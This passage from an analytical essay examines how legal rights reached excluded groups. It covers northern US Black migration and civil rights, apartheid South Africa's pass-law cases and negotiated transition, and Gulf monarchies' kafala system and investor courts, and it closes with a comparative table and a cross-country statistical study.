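Calderon, Fouka and Tabellini (2021), in *Racial Diversity and Racial Policy Preferences*, studied 1,263 counties outside the South from 1940 to 1970 to find out whether Black migrants brought votes for civil rights or caused a white backlash. Their main measure was the Democratic share of the vote for Congress, since northern Democrats had by then become the stronger supporters of civil rights.

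A simple comparison of counties could mislead, because migrants may have chosen places where politics was already changing. Calderon and colleagues therefore used the places where earlier migrants had settled to predict where later ones would go. People followed relatives and railway lines, and many Black Mississippians went to Chicago and St Louis. Suppose one county held 10 per cent of the Black Mississippians living outside their home state in 1940, and 300,000 more left Mississippi in the next decade. The method assigns 30,000 of them to that county, whatever its jobs or politics at the time. They repeated this for each southern state and used only the part of actual migration that the prediction explained.

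When the Black share of a county's population rose by one percentage point, the Democratic share of the vote rose by about 1.9 points. Even if all the newcomers had voted Democratic, they could not have produced this effect alone, so some existing residents must have switched. Calderon and colleagues use estimates of how Black people voted in eight northern cities to calculate that about seven white residents switched for every ten Black migrants. That figure is rough because it assumes that migrants voted as Black northerners already did.

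The same one-point rise also made it 5.7 percentage points more likely that the Congress of Racial Equality, a civil rights group with Black and white members, held a demonstration in the county. Members of Congress from districts that received more migrants in the 1940s signed more petitions to force civil rights bills out of committees, where powerful southern Democrats had been blocking them. In the 1950s, however, migration made districts more likely to elect conservative Republicans, and on average it no longer affected members' voting records.

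White support for civil rights depended on local conditions. Migration led to more demonstrations where the demand for labour was strong and to fewer where it was weak. The increase was also confined to counties with more segregated housing. Before 1965 civil rights laws mostly affected the South, and white northerners could support them while living in all-white neighbourhoods.

The evidence on voting is good. The result holds when the prediction uses only conditions in the South, such as cotton acreage, and counties with more predicted migrants had not already been moving towards the Democrats. The link to civil rights is less certain, because people also voted Democratic for economic reasons, and the survey evidence on white attitudes compares whole states. The study also cannot show that the Civil Rights Act would have failed without migration. The act needed Republican support, and 27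 of the 33 Republican senators voted to end the southern senators' filibuster. Calderon and colleagues do not claim that migration was the main cause of the change in northern opinion.

### A wide elite with a closed edge

North, Wallis and Weingast count the United States among the first open access societies, with the change mostly complete by 1880. This is fair for white men, but in the South the courts and the vote were closing to Black people in the same years, and stayed mostly closed for about eighty more. North and colleagues expect competition to help spread impersonal rights, but in Louisiana it had the opposite effect, because the Democrats responded to a close election by disenfranchising the voters who had made it close.

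It took force to bring Black southerners under the law in the 1860s and again, on a far smaller scale, after 1957. Both times, Black Americans had gained leverage over people outside the white South, first as soldiers and later as voters and workers in the North. Cotton planters in the South depended on Black labour, but this had given the workers little protection because planters and sheriffs could punish those who tried to leave. By the 1960s the planters needed far fewer workers, which may have weakened their resistance.

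Part of the first extension survived, and the second relied on it. Before the Civil War, Illinois, Michigan and most other northern states had refused to let Black men vote. The Fifteenth Amendment, adopted after the war, ended that exclusion, and northern states did not restore it. A sharecropper who moved from Mississippi to Chicago in 1944 could vote there because of the amendment, which Mississippi had evaded for half a century.

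## South Africa: courts for a minority and a majority whose labour was needed

South Africa's mines and a growing number of its factories still depended on Black labour in the 1960s, unlike the mechanised cotton farms of the American South. White people, about one in seven of the population by the 1980s, are the elite in this case because only their votes could bring down a government. Among themselves they had competitive elections and courts that sometimes ruled against ministers. In 1948 they elected the National Party, which turned older racial laws into the system it called apartheid, or separateness.

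### Ordinary law beside unchecked power

The German lawyer Ernst Fraenkel defended opponents of the Nazis in Berlin until he fled in 1938. Courts there still enforced contracts and leases, but the secret police could arrest a man whom a court had just acquitted. Fraenkel described this arrangement in *The Dual State* (1941). He distinguishes a "normative state", which generally respects its own laws, from a "prerogative state", which violates them, in a passage that LSE (2018) quotes. Officials of the prerogative state decided which cases belonged to it, so a German had rights only as long as the police took no interest in him. Fraenkel thought the regime kept ordinary law partly because businesses could not plan without it.

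Jens Meierhenrich (2009), in *Apartheid and the Law II*, also treats apartheid South Africa as a dual state. He quotes Dullah Omar, the first justice minister after apartheid, who called it a parliamentary democracy for whites and "a dictatorship for blacks". According to Meierhenrich, South African governments had long combined law with force, but they relied more on force after 1948, especially under P. W. Botha, who led the country from 1978 to 1989 and gave the army a large role in government.

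Fraenkel's idea needs some adjusting for South Africa, because much of apartheid was ordinary law. A Black man imprisoned for lacking the right permit had usually broken a published statute, and a court had convicted him. In Wallis's terms, the statute was an impersonal rule for a racial category. The prerogative state was more visible in the security laws, which let the police hold people without trial.

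Judges could hold officials to the words of a statute, but they could rarely overrule Parliament. They did so in 1952, when Parliament tried to take Coloured voters (people of mixed descent) off the common electoral roll in the Cape without the two-thirds majority that the constitution required. The government enlarged both the highest court and the Senate, got the two-thirds majority, and removed the voters in 1956.

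### The pass laws in court

Under section 10 of the Urban Areas Act, a Black person could not stay in a town for more than 72 hours without permission. The main exceptions were people who had lived there since birth, worked there for one employer for ten years, or lived there lawfully for fifteen, and their wives and young children. Everyone else needed a permit tied to a job. Police raided homes at night to check permits, and officials deported offenders to the "homelands", poor rural territories the government had set aside for Black people. A worker who lost his job for joining a union could also lose his right to live in the city.

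From 1968 the government made migrant workers go home every year to sign a new contract. Officials could then say that none of them had worked for ten years without a break.

Two families challenged these rules. Veli Komani had the right to live in Cape Town, but his wife lacked the residential permit that officials demanded. In August 1980 the country's highest court ruled for the couple. It held that such permits went further than the act allowed, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *S. African court weakens 'pass laws' for blacks*. Mehlolo Tom Rikhoto had worked for one company for ten years on annual contracts. Officials argued that each contract was a new job, according to Learn and Teach's account of the case. In May 1983 the highest court rejected that argument, so Rikhoto could stay in the city, change jobs and bring his family to live with him.

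*Review influx control*, a survey of the year's changes to the pass laws, reports an estimate that the ruling would immediately help 143,000 of the 800,000 migrant workers, and about 30,000 more each year. Both Black trade unions and employers' organisations welcomed it. Three months later Parliament changed the law so that a migrant's family could join him only in approved housing, and only if they had already been living with him before 26 August 1983. Housing was scarce and the authorities controlled most of it, so they could keep families out without breaking the court's ruling.

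The boards that ran the pass system also kept contesting individual claims after losing similar cases, according to *Pass laws* (1983). Workers did better when they had help. *Urban rights for 300* describes how about 300 employees of a textile mill at Mooi River got their residence rights after a union campaign.

These cases give limited support to Thompson's claim that law must sometimes be just for people to accept it. The government lost in its own courts and obeyed the judgments, but it could then rewrite the statute in a parliament that Komani and Rikhoto could not vote for. Courts also placed only limited checks on police powers. The Los Angeles Times' *Foes of S. Africa's Emergency Rule Win First Legal Victory* reported that in 1986 a judge freed a political detainee and held that courts could review police actions under the state of emergency. The highest court later sided with the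 government in the main emergency cases.

The government repealed the pass laws in July 1986. By then hundreds of thousands of people had moved to the cities without permission, employers wanted the controls gone, and many townships, the segregated Black suburbs, were in revolt.

### How unrest changed what business wanted

In *Forging Democracy from Below*, the political scientist Elisabeth Wood explains why white South Africa gave up its monopoly of the vote. Employers had long supported white rule because the state kept their workers cheap and obedient. Black miners earned no more in real terms in 1969 than in 1911, although their productivity had risen enormously. In Wood's account, the alliance between employers and the state broke down when strikes and protests made excluding the black majority cost more than it brought in.

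Repression had worked before. In 1960 police shot dead 69 people protesting against the pass laws at Sharpeville. The government then banned the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, protest died down for more than a decade, and foreign money poured in. But dock workers and others went on strike in Durban in 1973, and in 1976 police killed schoolchildren in Soweto, which set off more than a year of protest. The government legalised Black trade unions from 1979, hoping to control them, and they grew very quickly. From 1984 people in the townships revolted again, and by 1985 the government needed soldiers to keep control of some townships.

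*Un camino insurgente a la democracia* (Wood 2001) shows that private investment in South Africa fell as unrest grew, apart from a brief recovery when the gold price jumped around 1980. Long-term capital left the country after 1977. The rand lost 34 per cent of its value between 1983 and 1985, which made imported machinery much more expensive.

Heintz (2000), in *Distribution, investment, and employment in South Africa*, tried to separate the causes. He measured investment as the yearly growth of buildings and equipment in seven industries, and compared 1970–75 with 1985–92. The estimated contributions to the fall were:

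| Change between the two periods | Effect on yearly growth of capital, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| More unrest | −4.6 |
| Lower after-tax profit rate | −2.3 |
| Slower growth of output | −1.8 |
| Higher cost of capital | −0.1 (not statistically significant) |

Investors were slightly more sensitive to a typical change in profits than to a typical change in unrest, but unrest had increased much more. This result is limited as evidence for Wood's argument because Heintz built his index of unrest from strikes, detentions without trial and the size of the prison population, so it partly measures what the government did. He also left out sanctions, which grew in the same years, so the index may have picked up some of their effect. Fedderke (2006), in *From Chimera to Prospect*, studied 28 manufacturing industries with an index of state repression that didn't include strikes, and also found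 that political instability strongly reduced investment. The two studies make it fairly safe to say that the conflict frightened investors, but they can't show how much of this was due to the strikers.

Some economists think the trouble lay in profits. Malikane (2017), in *Profitability and Crisis in the South African Economy*, responds to an awkward finding by the economist Nicoli Nattrass, that total profits grew by 2.3 per cent a year while investment fell by 4.1 per cent a year. He argues that profit per unit of capital was falling, because firms used more and more machinery, and that this rate drives investment in the long run. This may be partly right, but Heintz allowed for the profit rate and still found a larger effect from unrest. A falling profit rate also doesn't obviously explain why businessmen talked to the ANC in 1985.

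In January of that year all the main business organisations, including the conservative Afrikaner ones, called for a common citizenship and an end to the pass laws. In September Gavin Relly, chairman of the mining giant Anglo American, led a group of executives to Zambia to meet the ANC's exiled leaders. *When Anglo met the ANC in Lusaka* (Financial Mail, 2022) reports that Thabo Mbeki, one of the leaders and later president, said Relly understood the depth of the crisis and needed the ANC's help to get out of it.

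Executives whom Wood interviewed in 1997 emphasised labour. One said that a 1987 strike in the gold mines had cost the companies $150 million. An official of the Chamber of Mines recalled that in the worst areas barricades often kept a fifth of the workforce from getting to work. By 1997 such people had good reason to remember themselves as reformers, so the public statements of 1985 are better evidence than the interviews.

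### Sanctions, the Cold War and reform from above

Foreign pressure was a serious problem for business. In the summer of 1985 American banks refused to renew their loans, and South Africa suspended repayment of much of its foreign debt. Wood argues that sanctions were largely a response to events inside the country. The biggest wave followed the state of emergency that Botha declared in July 1985, and she cites a statistical study which found that sanctions increased with the number of Black workers on strike. If so, sanctions were one way unrest hurt the elite. But this effect depended on foreign bankers and voters who cared about apartheid, and strikers in other countries cannot count on such support.

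The end of the Cold War better explains the timing. F. W. de Klerk, who had replaced Botha, legalised the ANC and the Communist Party in February 1990, less than three months after the Berlin Wall opened. He no longer had to fear that the ANC would bring Soviet influence, and the ANC had lost its main foreign backer and its best model for a state-run economy. The end of the Cold War does not explain why business leaders had wanted talks more than four years earlier.

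The government's reforms seem to have added to the pressure. Legal unions could organise bigger strikes. A new constitution in 1983 gave Coloured and Indian voters their own chambers of Parliament but gave Africans nothing, and many of the protests that followed opposed it.

Wood explains well why the economic elite changed its mind, but less well why the government gave way when it did. By her own account, the army could contain the revolt but not end it. *Compromise in South Africa* (2001) gives more weight to the military conflict and argues that by the late 1980s both parties saw negotiation as the only way out of an indefinite war. The threat-of-revolt model fits less well, since it predicts that a persistent threat will bring payments instead of the vote.

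### What the white minority kept

De Klerk's party negotiated knowing that it would almost certainly lose a free election. According to Heintz (2010), in *The Social Structure of Accumulation in South Africa*, business needed political stability, but restoring it could release demands for redistribution. The negotiators therefore wrote limits on redistribution into the constitution before the vote.

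The 1993 interim constitution and the 1996 final constitution both protected property. Under the final version, the state may take property only under a law of general application, for a public purpose or in the public interest, and with "just and equitable" compensation. Courts must consider the market price, but also how the owner got the property. People who lost land through racial laws after June 1913 can claim it back or receive something in return.

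The ANC had dropped nationalisation from its programme by 1992. White civil servants kept their jobs for a time, and parties with enough votes were entitled to cabinet seats in the first government. The National Party did not get the permanent veto for the white minority that it had wanted most.

Laws of 1913 and 1936 had confined African landownership to about 13 per cent of the country. The new property clause applied to everyone, so an impersonal rule now protected a distribution of land that racial laws had created. The clause has proved durable. In 2021 an amendment to allow expropriation without compensation won 204 votes in the National Assembly, 63 short of the two-thirds it needed. In January 2025 the president signed an act that permits nil compensation in some cases. Its supporters say the existing clause already allows this.

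Meierhenrich, in *The legacies of law*, argues that even illiberal law can help a country become democratic, because it reduces uncertainty. Courts had enforced white South Africans' contracts for generations, and the ANC's leaders included lawyers who had used the same courts against the state, so both sides could believe that a written guarantee would be honoured. The argument is plausible, but the two sides also settled under economic pressure, so the settlement cannot show how much of their trust came from law.

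### What legal equality has and has not delivered

Since 1994 the courts have ruled for poor people against a government that most of them elected. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ordered the state to make available in public hospitals a drug used to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. In 2021 it sent a former president, Jacob Zuma, to prison for contempt.

Incomes have been slower to change. Malikane cites estimates that the poorest 40 per cent of households received 5.2 per cent of national income in 1975 and 3.3 per cent in 2001. Unemployment, counting people who had given up looking for work, rose from about 20 per cent in 1970 to 46 per cent in 2000 and was still about a third in 2015. Nattrass, in *Post-Apartheid Democracy and Growth*, adds that the old white elite moved much of its wealth abroad and waited before investing at home.

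The vote did not make strikes safe either. Sil and Samuelson record in *Anatomy of a Massacre* that in August 2012 police killed 34 striking miners at the Marikana platinum mine, shooting some of them in the back.

### If employers had not needed the workers

Employers could replace individual strikers, and in 1987 the mining companies dismissed tens of thousands of men and broke the strike within three weeks. But employers could not replace the Black workforce as a whole, and Wood thinks this mutual dependence made a settlement possible. She contrasts it with civil wars in which the rebels live on income from diamonds or cocaine and neither side needs the other's cooperation to earn money.

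The government's treatment of Black people whose labour it did not need suggests how it might have treated the others had it not needed theirs. A 1967 circular told officials to move "non-productive" Black people out of white areas, including old people, widows and women with dependent children. By a widely used estimate, the state forced about 3.5 million people to move between 1960 and 1983. More than a million of them came from white-owned farms, where machines were replacing labourers and tenants. The Rikhoto judgment did not help such people, because it applied to workers who had spent ten years with one employer.

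The government had a plan that would have extended this treatment to everyone. Between 1976 and 1981 it declared four homelands independent, which stripped about eight million people of their South African citizenship. But the economy kept drawing workers back to the cities, which weakened the plan. If machines had done their work, strikes would have cost employers nothing, and the government would have had far less reason to let Black families live near white ones. Sanctions and guerrilla attacks might still have worn the government down, but a harsher partition seems more likely than a shared vote, especially if the government's income had not depended on workers.

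Employers have needed fewer workers since 1994. Fedderke finds that formal employment fell in the 1990s as mining and other industries cut jobs. Millions of unemployed South Africans cannot strike, yet they have kept their legal rights. They also have the vote, and by 2023 the government was paying social grants to more than 18 million people.

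## The Gulf monarchies: commercial law for investors and rulers who live on oil

Most workers in the Arab monarchies of the Persian Gulf are foreigners, unlike the Black South Africans whose government tried to make them foreigners by assigning them to homelands. The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council are Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation that includes Dubai and Abu Dhabi. Most of these governments get most of their revenue from oil and gas, and their rulers depend little on taxes from citizens.

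The elite in the Gulf monarchies consists of the ruling families and the large investors, local and foreign, who could take their money elsewhere. Other citizens get generous benefits but little say in government. Migrants do most of the work in private firms and have the weakest legal position. In 2024, foreigners made up 68 per cent of the population in Kuwait, 53 in Bahrain, 44 in Saudi Arabia and 43 in Oman, according to official statistics in GLMM's *GCC* (2026). Qatar and the UAE publish no such figures. *National and Foreign Populations in GCC Countries* (De Bel-Air, 2025) estimates that foreigners made up 88 per cent of the population in Qatar and 87 per cent in the UAE in 2022. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026) puts Qatar's share above 91 per cent.

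### A court for people who can go elsewhere

Dubai has little oil left and depends on trade, property and finance, so it needs investors more than its neighbours do. In 2004 it created the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a district with its own commercial law and its own courts. Abu Dhabi and Qatar later created similar districts.

Many of the judges are retired senior judges from abroad. According to the DIFC Courts' published biographies, they include a former chief justice of Western Australia, who now heads the courts, and a former chief justice of Australia's highest court. Others come from England, Scotland, Malaysia and the UAE itself. The courts' current statute, *Law No. (2) of 2025 Concerning Dubai International Financial Centre Courts* (Supreme Legislation Committee in the Emirate of Dubai), makes English their language. The courts apply the centre's own laws unless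 the parties have agreed on another country's.

Disputes involving firms in the centre, including claims by their employees, go to these courts automatically. Anyone else can use them for a civil or commercial dispute if both sides agree in writing. Neither side needs any connection with the UAE, according to Dubai Media Office's *DIFC Courts attract parties from UAE, 22 jurisdictions in H1 2026* (2026), so an Indian supplier and a German buyer could name these courts in their contract. In Wallis's terms this is an impersonal rule, since nobody needs a patron to get a hearing.

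In the first half of 2026, the parties chose the courts by agreement in 243 of 810 cases. Of those, 201 went to the small claims tribunal, where the average claim was about $26,000. Only 30 went to the main commercial court, and about half of these involved a party from outside the UAE.

The protection has limits. The ruler of Dubai appoints the financial centre's judges. He can remove one only for incapacity or misconduct, after an inquiry, but he also sets up the committee that holds the inquiry, and foreign judges serve on contracts that can end. If a debtor's assets lie outside the centre, the creditor has to enforce the judgment through the ordinary Dubai Courts, which may not reopen its merits. A special tribunal decides which court system handles overlapping cases. *DIFC Courts Update* (39 Essex Chambers, 2026) describes a dispute over a Singapore arbitration award that the tribunal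 sent entirely to the Dubai Courts because neither the companies nor the assets were in the centre.

The DIFC Courts hear civil claims and refer suspected crimes to Dubai's attorney general. They can therefore protect an investor against a business partner much better than against the police, a split that resembles Fraenkel's dual state. They do little for a labourer on a Dubai building site, because his employer would have to agree to use them and the clause that lets outsiders opt in does not mention employment claims.

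### The sponsor's permission

A migrant's right to live in a Gulf state has traditionally depended on a sponsor, usually his employer. Migration Policy Institute's *As the Gulf Region Seeks a Pivot* traces this system, called *kafala*, to the period of British control. A worker needed a "no-objection" certificate from his current employer to change jobs. Sponsors often kept workers' passports, and in some countries workers needed their sponsor's permission to leave. A worker who lost his job could also lose his right to live there, much as under South Africa's pass laws. In 2012 Saudi men earned on average two to seven times as much as foreign men in the same type of occupation.

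Qatar went furthest in changing the system. Its preparations for the 2022 football World Cup drew attention to migrants' deaths and unpaid wages, and trade unionists filed a complaint at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards. Qatar agreed to reforms, and the ILO began helping with them in 2018. According to Human Rights Watch's *Qatar* (2020), which assesses the main laws, the country was the first Gulf state to let all migrants change jobs before their contracts ended without the employer's consent. Qatar also set a minimum wage for all nationalities, now 1,000 riyals (about $275) a month, and abolished exit permits for most workers.

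The best evidence on enforcement is the record of job changes. Workers in Qatar made about 1.04 million applications to change jobs between September 2020 and October 2023, of which the ministry approved about 669,000 and rejected about 364,000, according to the advocacy group Migrant-Rights.org in *Qatar's performance reports on labour law reforms raises concern of regressing* (2023). In a country of three million people, that many approvals is a real change, even if some workers moved more than once. But a rejection rate of 35 per cent is high for something described in law as a right. Mondaq's *Qatar Expands Labour E-Services to Simplify Changing Employers* explains that under the current procedure the old employer can comment before the ministry decides. Human Rights Watch reports that in practice workers still need a signed letter from their old employer, and that leaving without permission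 remains a crime, called "absconding".

Workers also struggle to recover wages when clients have not paid their employer. Human Rights Watch's *Qatar Failure to Pay Contractors Harms Migrant Workers* (2025) examined two subcontractors that had trouble paying their workers for this reason. One had supplied workers to government agencies.

A Qatari law of 2026 gives workers more protection against wage violations but less power to demand better pay themselves. Employers who break the wage rules now risk up to a year in prison, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen. But the same law tightens the conditions for strikes and lets employers, with the ministry's approval, bar a worker from joining a competitor for up to two years, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Qatar Labor Law*. Qatar has also cut the time a foreigner has to leave after losing his residence permit from 30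 days to 14.

Reform can go backwards, as it did in Kuwait. Before July 2025, migrants in the private sector only had to notify the government before travelling, unless they would be away for more than six months. They now need their employer's approval for any trip abroad, according to International IDEA's *Employer-controlled exit permits introduced for migrant workers* (2025).

Rich and highly skilled foreigners, who could easily live somewhere else, have gained more security. The UAE offers some of them renewable five- or ten-year visas that don't require a sponsor, and Saudi Arabia sells permanent residence for 800,000 riyals, about $213,000.

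### Why rulers pay citizens whose taxes they do not need

A government that depends on taxes needs people to keep producing and to hand over part of their income, so taxpayers can ask for something in return. English kings confirmed Magna Carta in exchange for taxes, and William III had to keep calling Parliament to raise money. According to the rentier-state argument, a government with oil money can avoid this bargain because a small workforce, largely foreign if necessary, produces the income. The ruler can then spend it on police or on keeping citizens content.

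Kuwait's history partly supports the argument. Before oil, its ruling family relied heavily on customs duties paid by merchants, and in 1938 leading merchants pressed the ruler into accepting an elected council. He dissolved it within months. After oil exports began in 1946, he no longer needed the merchants' money. The state made many of them rich by giving them contracts and buying their land, and they mostly left government to the ruling family.

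But Kuwait adopted a constitution with an elected parliament in 1962, when oil income was already large. Iraq had claimed the country a year earlier, and the ruling family needed its citizens' loyalty. The family suspended the parliament in 1986 but promised to restore it while in exile after Iraq invaded in 1990, and voters elected a new one in 1992. A later emir suspended it again in 2024. So a ruler who did not need his citizens' taxes could still grant them political rights when he needed their support against a foreign enemy.

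New taxes do not always bring new rights, either. Saudi Arabia introduced a sales tax in 2018 and tripled it to 15 per cent in 2020 without giving citizens any new say. Even so, Gulf governments seem to worry about the connection. The Migration Policy Institute thinks they look for other income partly because taxing citizens could weaken their allegiance.

Citizens get subsidies, free public services and preference for well-paid state jobs. HiDubai Focus' *GCC Labour Force Reaches 31.8 Million, Female Workforce Sees Significant Growth* cites an official figure of 83.5 per cent for the share of working citizens in government jobs, but other totals in the report do not add up, so the figure is only a rough guide. Citizens have few political rights. In Qatar, criticising the emir is a crime. The country held its first election for most of the seats in its legislative council in 2021, and a referendum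 in 2024 ended such elections.

Kinship is one explanation for why the rulers are so generous to citizens with so little power, since the citizenries are small and most people become citizens by descent. But the benefits follow legal status more closely than family ties. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights* notes that a Qatari woman married to a foreigner cannot pass her nationality to her children. Since 1996, Qatar has also stripped members of the Ghufran clan of citizenship, and with it their state jobs and subsidies.

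Fear of unrest fits the timing better. When revolts spread through the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of extra spending on housing, wages and benefits. Bahrain's government, which had less money and faced a large protest movement, called in Saudi troops. The Saudi spending resembles the payments that elites make instead of extending the vote in Acemoglu and Robinson's model.

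Fear also helps explain why the much larger migrant population gets so little. A government can deport discontented migrants but usually not discontented citizens. In spring 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Bahrain used its unemployment fund to pay a month's wages to citizens working in private firms. Human Rights Watch's *Bahrain Migrant Workers Harmed by Conflict Get No Aid* (2026) found that the payments excluded migrants, who make up three quarters of the private workforce, although they had paid into the fund for years.

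It is hard to tell whether rulers are generous to gain legitimacy or out of fear, because a ruler whom citizens consider generous has less to fear. Another explanation, that rulers are generous mainly because it costs them little, can be partly tested. If it is right, benefits should be most secure where citizens are few relative to oil and gas income, and this is roughly the case. Qatar, with perhaps one citizen for every eight foreigners, still charges its citizens almost no tax. In Oman, where citizens are the majority and oil income per head is much lower, the government has legislated for an income tax on high earners from 2028. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, makes the related point that giving migrants citizenship would dilute what citizens receive.

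The rulers are probably generous mostly because they are afraid and because it costs them little. Neither reason gives citizens a right they could enforce if the ruler changed his mind. Since 2024 Kuwait has taken citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it by marrying Kuwaitis.

### The Ritz-Carlton, Riyadh

Saudi Arabia's own elite learned in November 2017 how little protection it had. King Salman set up an anti-corruption committee under his son, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, and let it arrest people, freeze their accounts and ban them from travelling regardless of existing laws. Within hours it was detaining princes, ministers and businessmen, many of them in the Ritz-Carlton in Riyadh. They included Prince Alwaleed bin Talal, a billionaire with large holdings in Citigroup and Twitter, and Prince Miteb bin Abdullah, whom the king had just dismissed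 as commander of the National Guard.

Earlier kings had kept the peace by dividing powers among branches of the family, one of which had the National Guard as its armed force. Financial Advisor's *Saudi Prince Discards Royal Balancing Act for One Man Rule* says the detentions ended this arrangement. The old system fits what North, Wallis and Weingast call a natural state.

Most of the detainees agreed to financial settlements in return for freedom, according to Los Angeles Times' *What's behind Saudi Arabia's anti-corruption crackdown* (2018), and the government did not publish the terms. In January 2019 the Royal Court announced that the committee had summoned 381 people and settled with 87 of them for about $106.6 billion in cash, property, companies and shares, as Daily Sabah (2019) reported. Three months earlier, the crown prince had said that the cases had so far yielded $35 billion,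 40 per cent of it cash, according to Chatham House's *After Khashoggi Disappearance, Business Sours on Mohammed bin Salman* (2018). The larger sum may include assets that the state had yet to receive. Some of the money may well have been stolen in the first place, but no public trial tested that.

The purge's effect on investment is harder to measure than the fear it caused, because no simple comparison can separate it from other causes. Gulf Business' *Saudi winds down corruption purge but scars linger* (2018), a Reuters report, warned that the purge could deter private investors for years. By the United Nations' count at the time, foreign direct investment fell from about $7.5 billion in 2016 to $1.4 billion in 2017, but most of 2017 came before the arrests, and investment rose to more than $3 billion in 2018. Saudi firms were also coping with late government payments, new fees and higher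 energy prices. In October 2018, Saudi agents killed the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, which also alarmed foreign investors.

Oil made the loss of confidence easier to bear. The state's Public Investment Fund could spend where private investors hesitated, and in 2022 it bought about 17 per cent of Alwaleed's company. Dubai, with little oil of its own, would have more to lose from a similar purge. This suggests that a ruler's independent income weakens the position of rich subjects as well as poor ones, but the evidence is not conclusive, since gas-rich Qatar and oil-rich Abu Dhabi also set up investor courts.

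### Where these rulers still need other people

The Gulf states are an imperfect model for rulers whose income comes from AI, because oil states still need a lot of human labour. They can easily replace any one migrant, but they cannot do without migrants altogether. Governments find new recruits in sub-Saharan Africa when South Asian workers become costly, and Saudi Arabia sent home more than 100,000 Ethiopians in 2022. Yet Human Rights Watch's *Gulf Countries Conflict Hardships Leave Migrants in Limbo* (2026) describes how migrants kept delivering food and water, staffing health services and maintaining infrastructure during the 2026 war. One of them, Saleh Ahmed from Bangladesh, died delivering water in the UAE on the first day of the war.

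The Gulf states need migrants as a group, but migrants have little bargaining power because they can rarely act together. The six governments ban trade unions, exclude migrants from them or restrict them so tightly that the unions achieve little, according to Human Rights Watch's *Gulf States* (2026). During the war, police searched workers' phones at random. A restaurant worker in Kuwait who earned 150 dinars a month said people faced fines of up to 1,000 dinars for keeping pictures of the attacks.

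Gulf rulers also depend on foreigners they cannot deport. They sell their oil and gas abroad and want foreign tourists and capital, which is why a complaint at the International Labour Organization in Geneva and the 2022 World Cup could lead Qatar to change its laws. For defence they rely heavily on the United States, whose bases Iran attacked in 2026. Kuwait's ruling family could return home in 1991 only after an American-led coalition drove out the Iraqi army.

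## What the cases share, and what cross-country studies find

The eight historical cases cover eleven societies. In each, law or custom protected one group much better than everyone else. The outsiders' bargaining power varied widely, and so did what happened to their gains.

| Society | Inside the law | Outside it | What outsiders could withhold or threaten | What came before an extension | Reversal |
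|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparta | Citizen men | Helots | Farm work, revolt | Theban invasion; later a king's need for money | Number of citizens collapsed |
| Athens | Citizen men | Slaves, women, resident foreigners; at first also poor Athenians | Rowing and fighting; trade | Strife over debt; a contest between aristocrats | Narrower citizenship from 451 BC |
| Rome | Patricians, then a wider nobility | Plebeians, then Italian allies, then provincials | Military service (provincials in 212 had little) | Soldiers' refusal to march; the Social War; an emperor's decree | Partial, as judges punished by rank |
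| Venice | Great Council families | Commoners | Money for wars, revolt | War costs, which opened the council to a few rich families | Council closed from 1297 |
| Poland-Lithuania | Nobles | Serfs, townspeople | Farm work, flight | Loss of territory in 1772 | Russian invasion of 1792 |
| England | Free landholders, then the propertied | Villeins, later wage workers | Rent, labour, riot | Labour shortage; rival courts; riots; party competition | Charters of 1381 cancelled; few later reversals |
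| Prussia | Nobles, officials | Serfs | Labour, military service, revolt | Defeat in 1806; revolution in 1848 | Partial, in 1816 |
| Russia | Nobles, officials | Serfs | Labour, military service, revolt | Defeat in the Crimean War; revolution in 1905 | Partial, in 1889 |
| United States | White men | Slaves, free Black people | Military service; later northern votes and labour | Civil War; later migration and protest | In the South, from the 1870s to the 1960s |
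| South Africa | White people | Black majority | Labour, revolt | Strikes, township revolts, foreign pressure | None since 1994 |
| Gulf monarchies | Ruling families, large investors | Migrants; other citizens in part | Little, because they can rarely act together | Foreign pressure on Qatar | Partial, as in Kuwait in 2025 |

All eleven elites depended on outsiders' work, so this dependence cannot explain why only some outsiders gained rights. It mattered more whether outsiders could leave or collectively refuse to work. An English villein could find another lord after the Black Death, and South African strikers could close a mine, but a slave in North Carolina could do neither safely.

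War or defeat came before an extension in seven of the societies: Sparta, Rome, Venice, Poland-Lithuania, Prussia, Russia and the United States. Several reversals came soon after an emergency passed. Richard II cancelled his charters within weeks of the Peasants' Revolt, and Prussia narrowed the terms of release after Napoleon lost.

### Did law among the elite come first?

In England, the United States and South Africa, law bound the powerful long before its protections were extended to others. Venice and Poland-Lithuania also had such law for centuries, but Venice admitted new families to its council only occasionally after closing it, in return for money or service, and Poland-Lithuania never freed its serfs. In imperial Rome, Prussia and Russia, rulers whom no court could bind gave outsiders new rights by decree. So the cases do not support the idea that the rule of law among elites is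 either necessary or sufficient for its extension to others.

Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn (2012), in *Institutional Transformations, Polity and Economic Outcomes*, tested the doorstep conditions statistically, scoring 108 countries on all three with 31 indicators from existing databases. Their score for rule of law among elites combines the existence of rules for the elite, the independence and impartiality of the courts, and the elite's obedience to judgments. Every full democracy scored more than three quarters of the way up this scale.

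That pattern could arise because elite law promotes democracy or because democracy improves the courts. To separate these explanations, they divided 93 countries into 57 former European colonies and 36 others. The variation in elite law that their model could not explain was almost twice as large among the former colonies, while the unexplained variation in democracy was about equal in both groups. If elite law promotes democracy, its extra variation among the former colonies should also affect democracy there. The method uses differences like this to estimate the effect in each direction.

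On the study's scales, a one-point rise in elite law raised democracy by 0.31 points, and a one-point rise in democracy raised elite law by 0.53. When the countries were divided differently, the effects were 0.27 and 0.43. Organisations that outlive their members were also associated with democracy. Political control of the military had no detectable effect on democracy or income, and seemed to follow from elite law and lasting organisations.

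These estimates are weak evidence about whether rule of law among elites comes first, because they use data for a single year, 2009. Gollwitzer Franke and Quintyn accept that the theory describes changes within countries over long periods, which they could not follow. Their method also assumes that rule of law among elites has the same effect on democracy in former colonies as elsewhere. Some results depended on which of two divisions they used. Rule of law among elites reduced income inequality under one and increased it under the other.

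Another problem with the index is that impartial courts serve everyone, so a high score may partly measure the wider rule of law that the theory is meant to explain. The estimates also leave out 15 countries because of data problems, including Singapore, Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman and the UAE. Kuwait had scored between South Africa and Bulgaria on elite law. Leaving out countries where the elite has decent courts but most people have little political power probably makes the link between elite law and democracy look stronger than it is.

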